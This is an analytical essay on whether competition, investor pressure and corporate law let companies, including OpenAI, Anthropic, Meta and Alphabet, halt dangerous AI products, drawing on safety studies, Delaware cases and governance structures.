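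Competition can make firms safer even when buyers can't see the particular risk. People having heart attacks don't compare hospitals, but a hospital that improves its management to attract other patients may save heart-attack patients too. Bloom and his colleagues used heart-attack survival partly because it reflects how well a hospital is run in general. Airline passengers can't inspect an engine, but they hear about crashes, and insurers and crews have their own reasons to avoid a dangerous airline. The government also kept its safety rules when it freed airlines to compete, so part of their good safety record may be due to the inspectors.

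It may be more accurate to say that competition makes firms supply more of whatever their customers reward, and that safety benefits only if customers reward it or it comes along with something they do reward. A worldwide AI disaster would mostly hurt people who aren't the company's customers, so in this respect it is more like exhaust fumes than a plane crash, which mostly hurts the airline's own passengers.

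### Pressure from investors

Managers also have shareholders to satisfy, whatever the law says they owe them. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked 401 financial executives what they would do to meet an earnings target. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55 percent said they would delay a new project, even at a small cost to the company's value. The question was hypothetical, and executives may have described themselves as more or less ruthless than they are. But admitting to sacrificing a company's value for a quarterly figure is unflattering, so they probably had little reason to exaggerate.

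In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied injury records that American workplaces reported to the federal safety agency. Compared with years when a company missed stock-market analysts' forecasts or beat them easily, injury rates were around a tenth higher in years when it just met or narrowly beat them. In those years, employees also had heavier workloads and companies cut discretionary spending by more than usual.

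The companies that beat their forecasts easily didn't have the most injuries, though they should have if a surge of orders was raising both profits and injuries without anybody cutting corners. The link was also weaker where unions were stronger. Workers know more about the dangers of their workplace than airline passengers know about an engine, but that knowledge seems to protect them mainly when they have some power over their employer.

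Airlines show a similar pattern. According to BYU, a study by Madsen compared the profits of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 with targets based on each airline's recent performance. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its target. For every 10 percent by which profits differed from the target, in either direction, an accident was 7 percent less likely. Madsen doesn't think managers consciously trade safety for profit.

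Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, while Madsen found that airlines were also fairly safe when they were doing much worse than usual. The two studies measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. An airline can have thin profits every year and still be close to its target. One that is far below its target might not reach it even by postponing some maintenance, so it has less reason to postpone it. Both results are correlations, and Madsen's targets come from the airlines' own past rather than from investors' demands. Caskey and Ozel's study is therefore better evidence on investors, though it concerns workplace injuries rather than dangers to the public.

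### From cutting corners to stopping

These researchers measured how carefully firms did work they continued to do. None of them observed a firm deciding whether to abandon a product, so their findings don't show how often competition prevents a firm from stopping, though they offer some evidence of how much freedom competition leaves it.

Competition left inspection stations in New York quite a lot of room to be strict. Bennett and colleagues ranked the stations by how many cars they passed. The strictest tenth in the state included 10.9 percent of the stations that never had a rival within 0.2 miles and 9.1 percent of those that had at least one. So strict stations were only a little rarer when drivers could easily go elsewhere. Strictness lost them some customers, but many evidently stayed in business, so it would be hard to argue that competition forced every station to cheat.

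Of the groups discussed here, the protein researchers are the most similar to firms deciding whether to accept a delay. Their projects took about 21 months on average, and the most promising ones took a little over two months less, or roughly a tenth. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much losing a race to publish hurts scientists. Winners received more attention, but the losing team was only 2.6 percent less likely to publish its work. A scientist who took a few more weeks to be careful was therefore risking some prestige, but seldom the whole project. A company would risk more by delaying if its customers would switch to the first product on sale and stay with it.

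Firms also lose much more business by stopping than by being careful. An honest garage loses a few customers a year, while one that stops testing cars loses all of its testing business. Competition could therefore have a small effect on care and still make stopping ruinous. On the other hand, a halt is harder to hide than cutting corners, which firms usually do in secret. Rivals who see a halt may slow down as well, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, and a regulator doesn't need to test thousands of cars to confirm that a garage has stopped.

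Investor pressure can also favor delay. More than half of the executives in the 2005 survey said they would postpone a new project to meet a target, and research was among the things they would cut. If a risky technology is expensive and years away from making money, shareholders who want profits now may welcome a delay. Frontier AI companies are probably in the opposite position, since their investors are mostly paying for future growth.

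The garages also give some idea of how quickly other firms can replace one that leaves. Over the four years, 2,234 stations stopped testing and about 2,000 new ones started. Bennett and colleagues don't suggest that any owner stopped for reasons of conscience. But if one had closed rather than pass dirty cars, its customers would still have needed certificates, and most could have found another station nearby.

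## Does the law oblige directors to keep going?

Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies have their legal home, require directors to run an ordinary company for the benefit of its stockholders. But they let the directors decide how, and they rarely overrule an honest decision, even one that costs the stockholders a lot of money. This gives directors more freedom than some executives claim. Those executives say that the law requires directors to maximise profit, so a board that stopped a lucrative product to protect outsiders would lose in court.

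### What a shareholder would have to prove

Suppose that the board of an AI company listens to its safety staff and votes to halt a model. The shares fall by a third, and an angry shareholder sues. A Delaware judge would start from the business judgment rule, which is a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was best for the company. Chancellor Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, explains how a challenger can overcome it. The shareholder would have to do roughly the following:

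1. Win the right to sue. The company suffered the loss, so the decision to sue normally belongs to its board. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must usually give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of the directors could decide impartially.
2. Attack the way the directors decided. The shareholder can show that most of those who approved the halt had a personal interest in it, didn't inform themselves properly or acted in bad faith. The directors would then have to prove that the halt was entirely fair.
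3. Failing that, show that no rational business purpose could explain the halt.

This shareholder would probably lose. The directors took advice before deciding, and any who own shares lost money with the other shareholders. They could also easily show a rational business purpose for keeping a dangerous product off the market, since an accident could bring lawsuits, frighten customers and provoke harsh regulation. The judge wouldn't ask whether these reasons justified the cost. A board that voted without reading anything, or whose members held stakes in a rival, would be more likely to lose.

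The hard case is a board that openly says a halt will cost its shareholders money and benefit only outsiders. Few boards would need to say this, but two famous defendants came close to saying it.

### Ford's dividends and craigslist's free advertisements

In the year to July 1916 the Ford Motor Company made about $60 million in profit, and it had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58 percent of the shares, announced that the company would pay no more special dividends. He planned to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, roughly double the factory and build a smelter. John and Horace Dodge, who together owned a tenth of the company, sued. Ford had said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of his industrial system, and his testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money.

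Justice Ostrander (1919), in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change it. The Michigan Supreme Court therefore made the company pay a large dividend, but it refused to block its planned expansion, even though the planned price cut meant giving up at least $48 million in the coming year. The court reasoned that plans must often look far ahead and that "judges are not business experts".

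So the company lost only on the dividend, where a controlling owner was holding back cash that the business didn't need and sounded as if his motive was philanthropic. Ford may have had better reasons than he gave. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a very profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for its huge new River Rouge factory. Kawaguchi cites a law professor who ranks Ford's testimony among the worst ever by any corporate defendant. The company might have kept the money if he had testified more carefully. The decision doesn't bind Delaware's courts, but Miller (2023), in *Reflections on Teaching Dodge v. Ford*, lists about a dozen Delaware cases that uphold the same principles.

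One of those cases involved craigslist, a website for classified advertisements. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. Nearly all advertisements were free, and the only income came from job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. In 2004 the auction company eBay paid $32 million for a deal that gave it 28.4 percent of the shares, and in 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States.

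Newmark and Buckmaster, who owned the rest, responded with a "poison pill", a device that makes it prohibitively expensive for anyone to acquire a large stake without the board's consent. They said they wanted to prevent a future owner from abandoning the free service, even after Newmark and Buckmaster had died. They also offered new shares on terms that eBay declined, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9 percent.

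Chandler canceled both measures. He rejected the stated reason for the pill and found that the two men had adopted it to punish eBay for competing with craigslist. He admired their wish to serve the public, but they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, and he held that they therefore had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

Chandler wrote that sentence about a takeover defence, though it sounds like an order to maximise profit. Directors who adopt such a defence must show that they faced a real threat and responded reasonably, which is a stricter test than the business judgment rule. For ordinary decisions, he wrote, the court would not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular company culture would eventually help the stockholders. He didn't order craigslist to charge for any advertisements, and he noted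 that the two men could carry on as before as long as they held a majority.

The case is also somewhat relevant to competitive pressure. For years craigslist gave up income that its rivals would have taken, and it remained the most-used classifieds site in the country with about 34 employees to eBay's 16,000. But craigslist needed very little capital, whereas a frontier AI company needs billions of dollars.

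### When the company is for sale

Directors have much less freedom when they are selling the company. In 1985 Pantry Pride tried to buy the cosmetics company Revlon against its board's wishes. The directors preferred another bidder, the investment firm Forstmann Little. They gave it an option to buy parts of Revlon, promised to deal with nobody else and agreed to pay it $25 million if the deal fell through. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order blocking these terms because they had in effect ended the auction. In its written opinion of March 1986, the court also objected that the directors had favored holders of Revlon's debt at the shareholders' expense.

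Terrell (2024), in *Revlon in Review*, quotes the best-known line of the *Revlon* opinion, that the directors had become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". Directors have this duty once a company is for sale or its break-up has become inevitable. A board that halts a product isn't selling the company, so *Revlon* doesn't affect the decision. But if the halt weakened the company so much that the directors later decided to sell it for cash, they couldn't take a lower bid from a buyer who promised to keep the product off the market.

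None of the three courts ordered a company to make or sell anything. Ford had to pay a dividend, craigslist had to drop two defensive measures and Revlon had to let the bidding continue.

### The duty to look for danger

Directors can also face legal trouble for continuing development. Delaware law requires them to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company, which is known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a health-care company of that name. They breach it if they set up no system for reporting problems to the board, or knowingly fail to monitor the one they have.

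In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) applied this to Blue Bell, which makes almost only ice cream. Three people died in 2015 after listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through its factories. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. According to the shareholder who sued, inspectors had found dripping pipes and other hygiene problems since 2009, and ten tests for listeria came back positive in 2014. The managers knew, but the minutes of that year's board meetings didn't mention listeria. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

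Strine and his colleagues revived the case after a lower court dismissed it. Blue Bell argued that it had safety manuals and that regulators inspected its plants. The judges replied that this showed only what managers did, and that the question was whether the board had tried at all to learn about a risk so central to the business.

In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let a similar case proceed against Boeing's directors over the two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021), the shareholders alleged that the board had no adequate system for reporting on aircraft safety and had ignored a red flag. Fortune (2021) reports that Zurn dismissed the claims against individual executives and attributed the failure to the board. She acknowledged that the passengers and their families were the main victims, but said that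 corporate law recognizes "another set of victims", the company and its stockholders, who had lost billions of dollars.

Both rulings only let the lawsuits go ahead. The Boeing case ended in a settlement, which reached the court in February 2022, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). Shareholders usually lose such cases, because most boards can point to a committee or a regular report. Strine mentions an earlier suit over Citigroup's subprime losses, which failed; the shareholders didn't deny that the bank had procedures for monitoring risk.

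The duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to find out about a danger, but it doesn't require them to stop once they know. A board that reads an alarming safety report, discusses it seriously and decides to continue has probably done what the law requires, unless continuing would be illegal. Blue Bell and Boeing also worked under detailed safety regulation, and it is less clear what a board must monitor when a technology has few rules. Any damages for breaching the duty normally go to the company, so people the company hurt would have to sue on other grounds.

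### Companies with a public purpose

Since 2013 Delaware has offered another legal form, the public benefit corporation, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. They could halt a product and say openly that this would hurt stockholders and help outsiders, which an ordinary board can't safely say.

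But the law doesn't force directors to favor safety. They satisfy their duty if they are well informed, have no personal stake and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A decision to keep going would usually pass this test too.

Members of the public can't sue to enforce the duty, even if they are the people the company promised to benefit. Only stockholders can, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. Stockholders in a private company worth $100 billion would therefore need a stake of $2 billion, but only $2 million if the company were listed.

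In the United Kingdom, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they honestly consider most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. They must also take into account the long term, employees, the community and the environment, among other things. These interests don't have equal standing with the shareholders', unlike in a Delaware public benefit corporation. But because success is judged by the directors' own honest view, a British board could defend a halt in much the same way as an ordinary American one.

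### What the owners want

If directors are to serve the shareholders, their duty depends on what the shareholders want. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic answer in "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits", a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that an executive is an employee of the owners and should do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, an executive who reduces pollution by more than the law requires and more than is good for the company is spending other people's money. The executive is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds, though no one elected him to do so. Friedman thought shareholders who care about pollution could spend their own dividends on reducing it.

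Friedman also doubted that such an executive would last. Shareholders or a new owner would dismiss him, and customers and employees could leave for less scrupulous competitors.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in "Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value" (2017). They agree that managers should serve the owners but deny that owners want only money. Friedman's division of labor works if shareholders can use their dividends to undo a company's harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, and often they can't. One of their examples is a retailer that sells high-capacity magazines for guns. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings would probably achieve more by having the retailer stop selling the magazines than by giving its profits to a campaign for gun control.

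Suppose a product earns $10 million and does damage that would cost $50 million to repair. Stopping the sale would cost shareholders $10 million, whereas selling the product and then paying for the repairs would leave them with a $40 million loss. Someone with 1 percent of the shares gives up only $100,000 by voting to stop, so even a mildly public-spirited shareholder might do it. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to ask their shareholders to vote on such questions.

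This reply seems good where the harm can't be repaired, and no one could use dividends to repair a worldwide AI disaster. It is weaker where a competitor is likely to make the sales instead. If another shop sells the same gun magazines, the shareholders give up the profit and buyers still get the magazines. Friedman would leave the problem to elected governments, which can bind every seller at once, but this gives no protection until they act.

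Hart and Zingales also argue that a takeover can leave a company with an owner who ignores the harm, even though most of the old shareholders would have voted against it. When a buyer who cares only about profit offers a slightly higher price, each small shareholder sells, knowing that one sale will hardly affect the outcome.

### Who can replace the board

Directors can lawfully delay, pause or halt a product for any reason they honestly and rationally connect with the company's long-term interests. They may not knowingly break the law for profit, and they must make some effort to learn about the company's central dangers. In an ordinary company, they also may not abandon the aim of making money while other stockholders object. Within these limits they have wide discretion, and how they use it depends largely on who elects them.

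Ford lost his case but still owned 58 percent of the company, so he kept control of its prices and factories. Newmark and Buckmaster kept control of craigslist. Chandler even upheld their change to the board elections, which took away eBay's guaranteed seat, because Delaware law doesn't entitle minority stockholders to one. Founders with most of the votes can keep a halt in place for as long as they are willing to bear the cost.

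Directors without such a majority behind them are in a weaker position. The business judgment rule would protect them from paying damages, but stockholders who dislike a halt can still vote for a new board that will reverse it, without having to prove bad faith or anything else.

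## Can a company be built so that it is able to stop?

Ordinary stockholders can't vote out the people who control several AI companies. OpenAI gave control to a nonprofit's board, and Anthropic gave it to a trust and the company's founders. The founders of Meta and of Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept control. Whether such a company can stop depends on who can order it to stop, who can remove that person, and who loses money if it does.

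### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and on paper it had about as much authority as a board can have. The directors' duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board. The directors also chose their own successors, so no outsider could vote them out.

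On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with them but giving no details. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing them to take him back, but on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive.

Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would run a new AI group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

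The directors gave in because the staff could leave, not because anyone outvoted them. The staff had money at stake as well as a leader they liked. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and press reports that weekend said the sale was in doubt. The letter doesn't show how many people would have signed it without the share sale.

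Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared. The directors could therefore have ruined OpenAI without stopping its work. This would have been an extreme case of replacement, because many of the same people would have continued that work at another company.

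### Was it a fair test?

The directors weren't trying to halt development when they dismissed Altman. Shear wrote that they had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and had nothing to do with safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but hadn't expected to destabilize the company, and that they had moved quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

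This supports a rival reading, that the board had enough authority but used it badly. Employees asked for reasons and got none they found convincing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a fuller account only in May 2024. She said that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman hadn't disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had misinformed the directors about safety procedures. If the staff had heard this on the first day, from a board with a permanent successor ready, fewer of them might have threatened to leave.

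Toner and Tasha McCauley, another departing director, argued instead in *The Economist* that companies' self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The two readings are compatible. The directors' silence probably explains why the staff turned against them so fast, but a well-explained halt would have threatened the same share sale, and the jobs Microsoft offered would have been just as attractive. A two-month delay would have been a much smaller provocation, so the crisis is weaker evidence about delays than about halts, and even about halts the evidence is indirect.

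### What the 2025 restructuring gave the foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated further safeguards. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can require safety measures, up to and including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Such a refusal to release wouldn't by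 itself prevent OpenAI from using the model internally or training the next one.

The committee's power is clearer than the 2023 board's because it can block one product without dismissing anybody. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people supervise the company and run it. A halt would also reduce the money the Foundation could give away. If it cut OpenAI's value by a third, the Foundation's original stake would fall by more than $40 billion.

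The safeguards may not last, either. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, divides control between two groups. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, sets out five classes of shares:

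| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
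| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |

The trust is a body of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the general vote, which elects the other three. One of the trust's four seats needs additional approval, as Zinner notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), so the trust can fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority. The trustees choose their successors for renewable one-year terms, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

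The trust can't order a halt. Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed, they would have to find directors willing to overrule or dismiss him. Those directors would face the same problem OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

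A vacant board seat can affect whether a company is able to stop. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum writer loops (2026), describes the board in October 2026, shortly before the listing. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The chief executive, Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. If the trust's directors had voted to stop and the others to continue, he would have made the decision.

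The design does much more for a chief executive who wants to stop. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Public stockholders can't force him to break that promise, because they can't dismiss him or elect a board that would. Removing him would require either the founders and the trust to turn against him, or the trust's directors alone to vote together.

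The founders can direct their special share only if at least four of the seven agree, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the other stockholders, as The Legal 500 explains in *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). So if three founders supported a halt, three opposed it and one wouldn't choose, the public would in effect decide any stockholder vote on it. The Legal 500 adds that the first draft of the filing left control with the trust, and the founders' share appeared only in a later draft.

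### Who can overrule or end the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it allowed a large supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* called this a failsafe for an experimental design and said the threshold would rise as the trust gained power. Because Anthropic didn't publish the figures, the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned whether the trust had any real independence. If a few big investors could together reach the threshold, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors approved.

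An earlier charter also required approval from 75 percent of the board for any charter amendment that changed the trust's powers, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Once the trust had elected most of the directors, those directors could have blocked such an amendment. But amending the charter was only one way to weaken the trust. By October 2026, the charter gave stockholders no means of overriding the trustees, and loops concluded that any such power must be in the trust's own unpublished agreement.

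The listing gave insiders a larger role. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The employees would vote with their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots based almost entirely on how much stock each has pledged to charity.

That is a clever choice of voters if the aim is to protect a costly halt. Someone who has promised most of a fortune to charity has less to lose personally when the share price falls, though the charity loses just as much. But these voters also work for the founders, so the trust is strongest when the founders and employees disagree. In a dispute between the trustees and Amodei, the employees might side with him, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

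Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may well be good at asking executives hard questions, but they will depend heavily on Anthropic's own researchers to judge whether a model is safe.

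### Founders who answer to nobody

At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold shares with ten votes each. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of Meta's votes while owning roughly an eighth of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's votes with a similar stake. No coalition of other stockholders can remove them or reverse their decisions.

Mark Zuckerberg has shown how much money a founder can lose on an unpopular decision without being forced to reverse it. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner publicly asked him to limit Meta's spending on virtual worlds to $5 billion a year. The division building them lost $13.7 billion that year, $16.1 billion the next and $17.7 billion in 2024. A founder who can sustain such losses despite investors' objections could also afford to delay a project they support.

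However, Meta's share structure gives Mark Zuckerberg no reason to stop, and it protects him from stockholders who ask for more caution. Meta spent years resisting activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The *New York Times* reported in January 2023 that Larry Page and Sergey Brin had returned to help plan Alphabet's response to ChatGPT, so its controlling founders were helping the company move faster.

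The same objection applies to Anthropic's founders, although their company's charter includes a public purpose. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Founders who believe this may use their freedom from stockholders to keep going.

The founders also have large stakes in the company. Dario Amodei held about 245 million Class A shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so a one-third fall in the share price would cost him nearly $7 billion. But he and his co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which would reduce his personal loss to about $1.4 billion.

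| Design | Who can order a stop | Who can remove them | Who loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in November 2023 | The nonprofit's board | On paper, only the directors themselves | Staff and investors, but not the independent directors |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The chief executive or the board; the safety committee can block a release | The Foundation's board | The Foundation, staff and investors |
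| Anthropic since its listing | The chief executive or the board | The board for the chief executive; the trust and the founders for the directors | Founders, staff, investors and charities, but not the trustees |
| Meta and Alphabet | The founders | Nobody, while they keep most of the votes | The founders and all other stockholders |

Founders have more to lose by stopping than almost anyone else. The people with the least to lose are the independent directors OpenAI had in 2023 and Anthropic's trustees, but the directors failed the first time they tried to use their power, and the trustees can act only through a board.

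### Pressure that doesn't need a vote

One danger is what the economists Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of a company with many small owners to end up pursuing profit alone, even though most of those owners would give up some profit to avoid doing harm. One cause is a takeover by a buyer who doesn't care about the harm.

Anthropic has, for now, prevented a buyer from taking control by acquiring its Class A shares, which together carry only 49.9 percent of the general vote. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar defense, since it appoints the whole board.

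But OpenAI gave up its limits on investors' returns without a takeover. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced these caps with ordinary shares. OpenAI needed capital, and the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. That condition gave SoftBank influence over the company's structure without a seat on the board.

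Soon after Altman's return, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita made a more general criticism in "AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance" (2023). He argued that denying stockholders control doesn't remove the profit motive, because a company also depends on skilled employees and on whoever supplies its money and computers. Independence doesn't make trustees good at their job either, because people with no stake in the company lose nothing whether they stop it or fail to act.

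His criticism fits Anthropic quite well. Amazon and Google held 14.6 and 13.4 percent of its stock after the listing and can't vote on general matters. But suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, and it has promised to spend about $900 billion, nearly all on computing. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

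Anthropic's employees could also lose money in a halt. From the first day of trading they could sell up to 10 percent of their shares, but most existing holders faced restrictions lasting up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A halt in those months would have reduced the value of shares that most employees couldn't yet sell, much as Altman's dismissal threatened the share sale at OpenAI. Anthropic could limit the damage by paying its staff well during a pause and giving them safety research to do, but a rival could still offer them jobs building the next model.

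## Why do organisations carry on after people inside see the danger?

An organisation may carry on with a project that its own staff think is dangerous or doomed, even when it has no serious competitor and its leaders have full power to stop. Researchers have proposed several reasons. Managers may keep investing to justify what they have already spent. Large organisations find it hard to change direction, people get used to warning signs, and a firm with only one project has nothing to fall back on. Where these explanations hold, a firm could fail to stop even if its rivals had stopped first.

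### Putting more money into a bad decision

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing or dangerous course because of what has already gone into it. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played the financial head of a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while the others learned that someone else had already chosen. Each student then saw how the divisions had done over the next five years, with either good or bad results for the chosen one, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

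Students who had picked a division themselves and then saw it do badly gave it about $13 million. The other groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million on average. Staw argued that people who feel responsible for a bad decision invest more, hoping to prove it right.

Later attempts to replicate this result have had mixed success. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) and found no escalation. Participants gave more to the division that was doing better, whoever had chosen it. Unlike Staw's students, they didn't have to justify their first choice in writing, which may have made them feel less committed to it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course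 of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and faced a loss. The tendency is probably real, but weaker or less dependable than the original figures suggest.

Managers may also persist because other people admire persistence. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision-makers who kept going after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. So a manager who sees a project's problems clearly could still have a selfish reason to continue.

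Ross and Staw (1993) studied the Shoreham nuclear plant near New York City in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and the company abandoned the plant without operating it commercially.

The Long Island Lighting Company's reasons for continuing with the Shoreham nuclear plant changed over time. At first the plant looked like a good investment because demand for electricity was growing quickly. Later, managers had staked their reputations on it, and wounded pride may have kept the project going for years. By the 1980s the company had so much capital in the plant that writing it off could have led to bankruptcy, so its fear of stopping was rational. It finally gave up Shoreham in a deal with New York State that let it raise electricity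 prices, which passed much of the loss on to its customers.

### Routines, suppliers and skills

Some organisations resist a change of course even when nobody's pride is at stake. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman offered an explanation in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). Customers and investors prefer organisations that deliver the same quality every time and can account for what they do. That takes settled routines and clear lines of authority, which are hard to change. An organisation that changes its basic purpose or technology becomes less reliable while it reorganises, and is more likely to fail. Over time, then, most of the survivors are organisations that don't change course easily. (Some theorists go further and argue that a corporation has aims of its own.)

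Some of the best evidence comes from *Resetting the Clock* (1993), a study by Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett of 1,011 Finnish newspapers between 1771 and 1963. A newspaper that changed its content or how often it appeared was more likely to close soon afterward, though the risk faded with time. But Heather Haveman found in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (1992) that some Californian savings banks did better by moving into new businesses after the rules of their industry changed.

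Hannan and Freeman's theory of inertia is about an organisation's core features, such as its purpose and main technology, so it applies much more to a halt than to a short delay. Inertia can also make an organisation more cautious, because one that is used to stopping for safety checks will tend to keep doing so.

The historian Thomas Hughes described a similar force beyond the firm, which he called technological momentum. As a technology grows, it acquires factories, along with specialised engineers, suppliers and customers who have reasons to keep it going. His example in *Technological Momentum in History* (1969) was the German chemical company BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia by combining gases under very high pressure. After the war, its engineers looked for other uses for their skills and equipment, and went on to make methanol, and then gasoline from coal.

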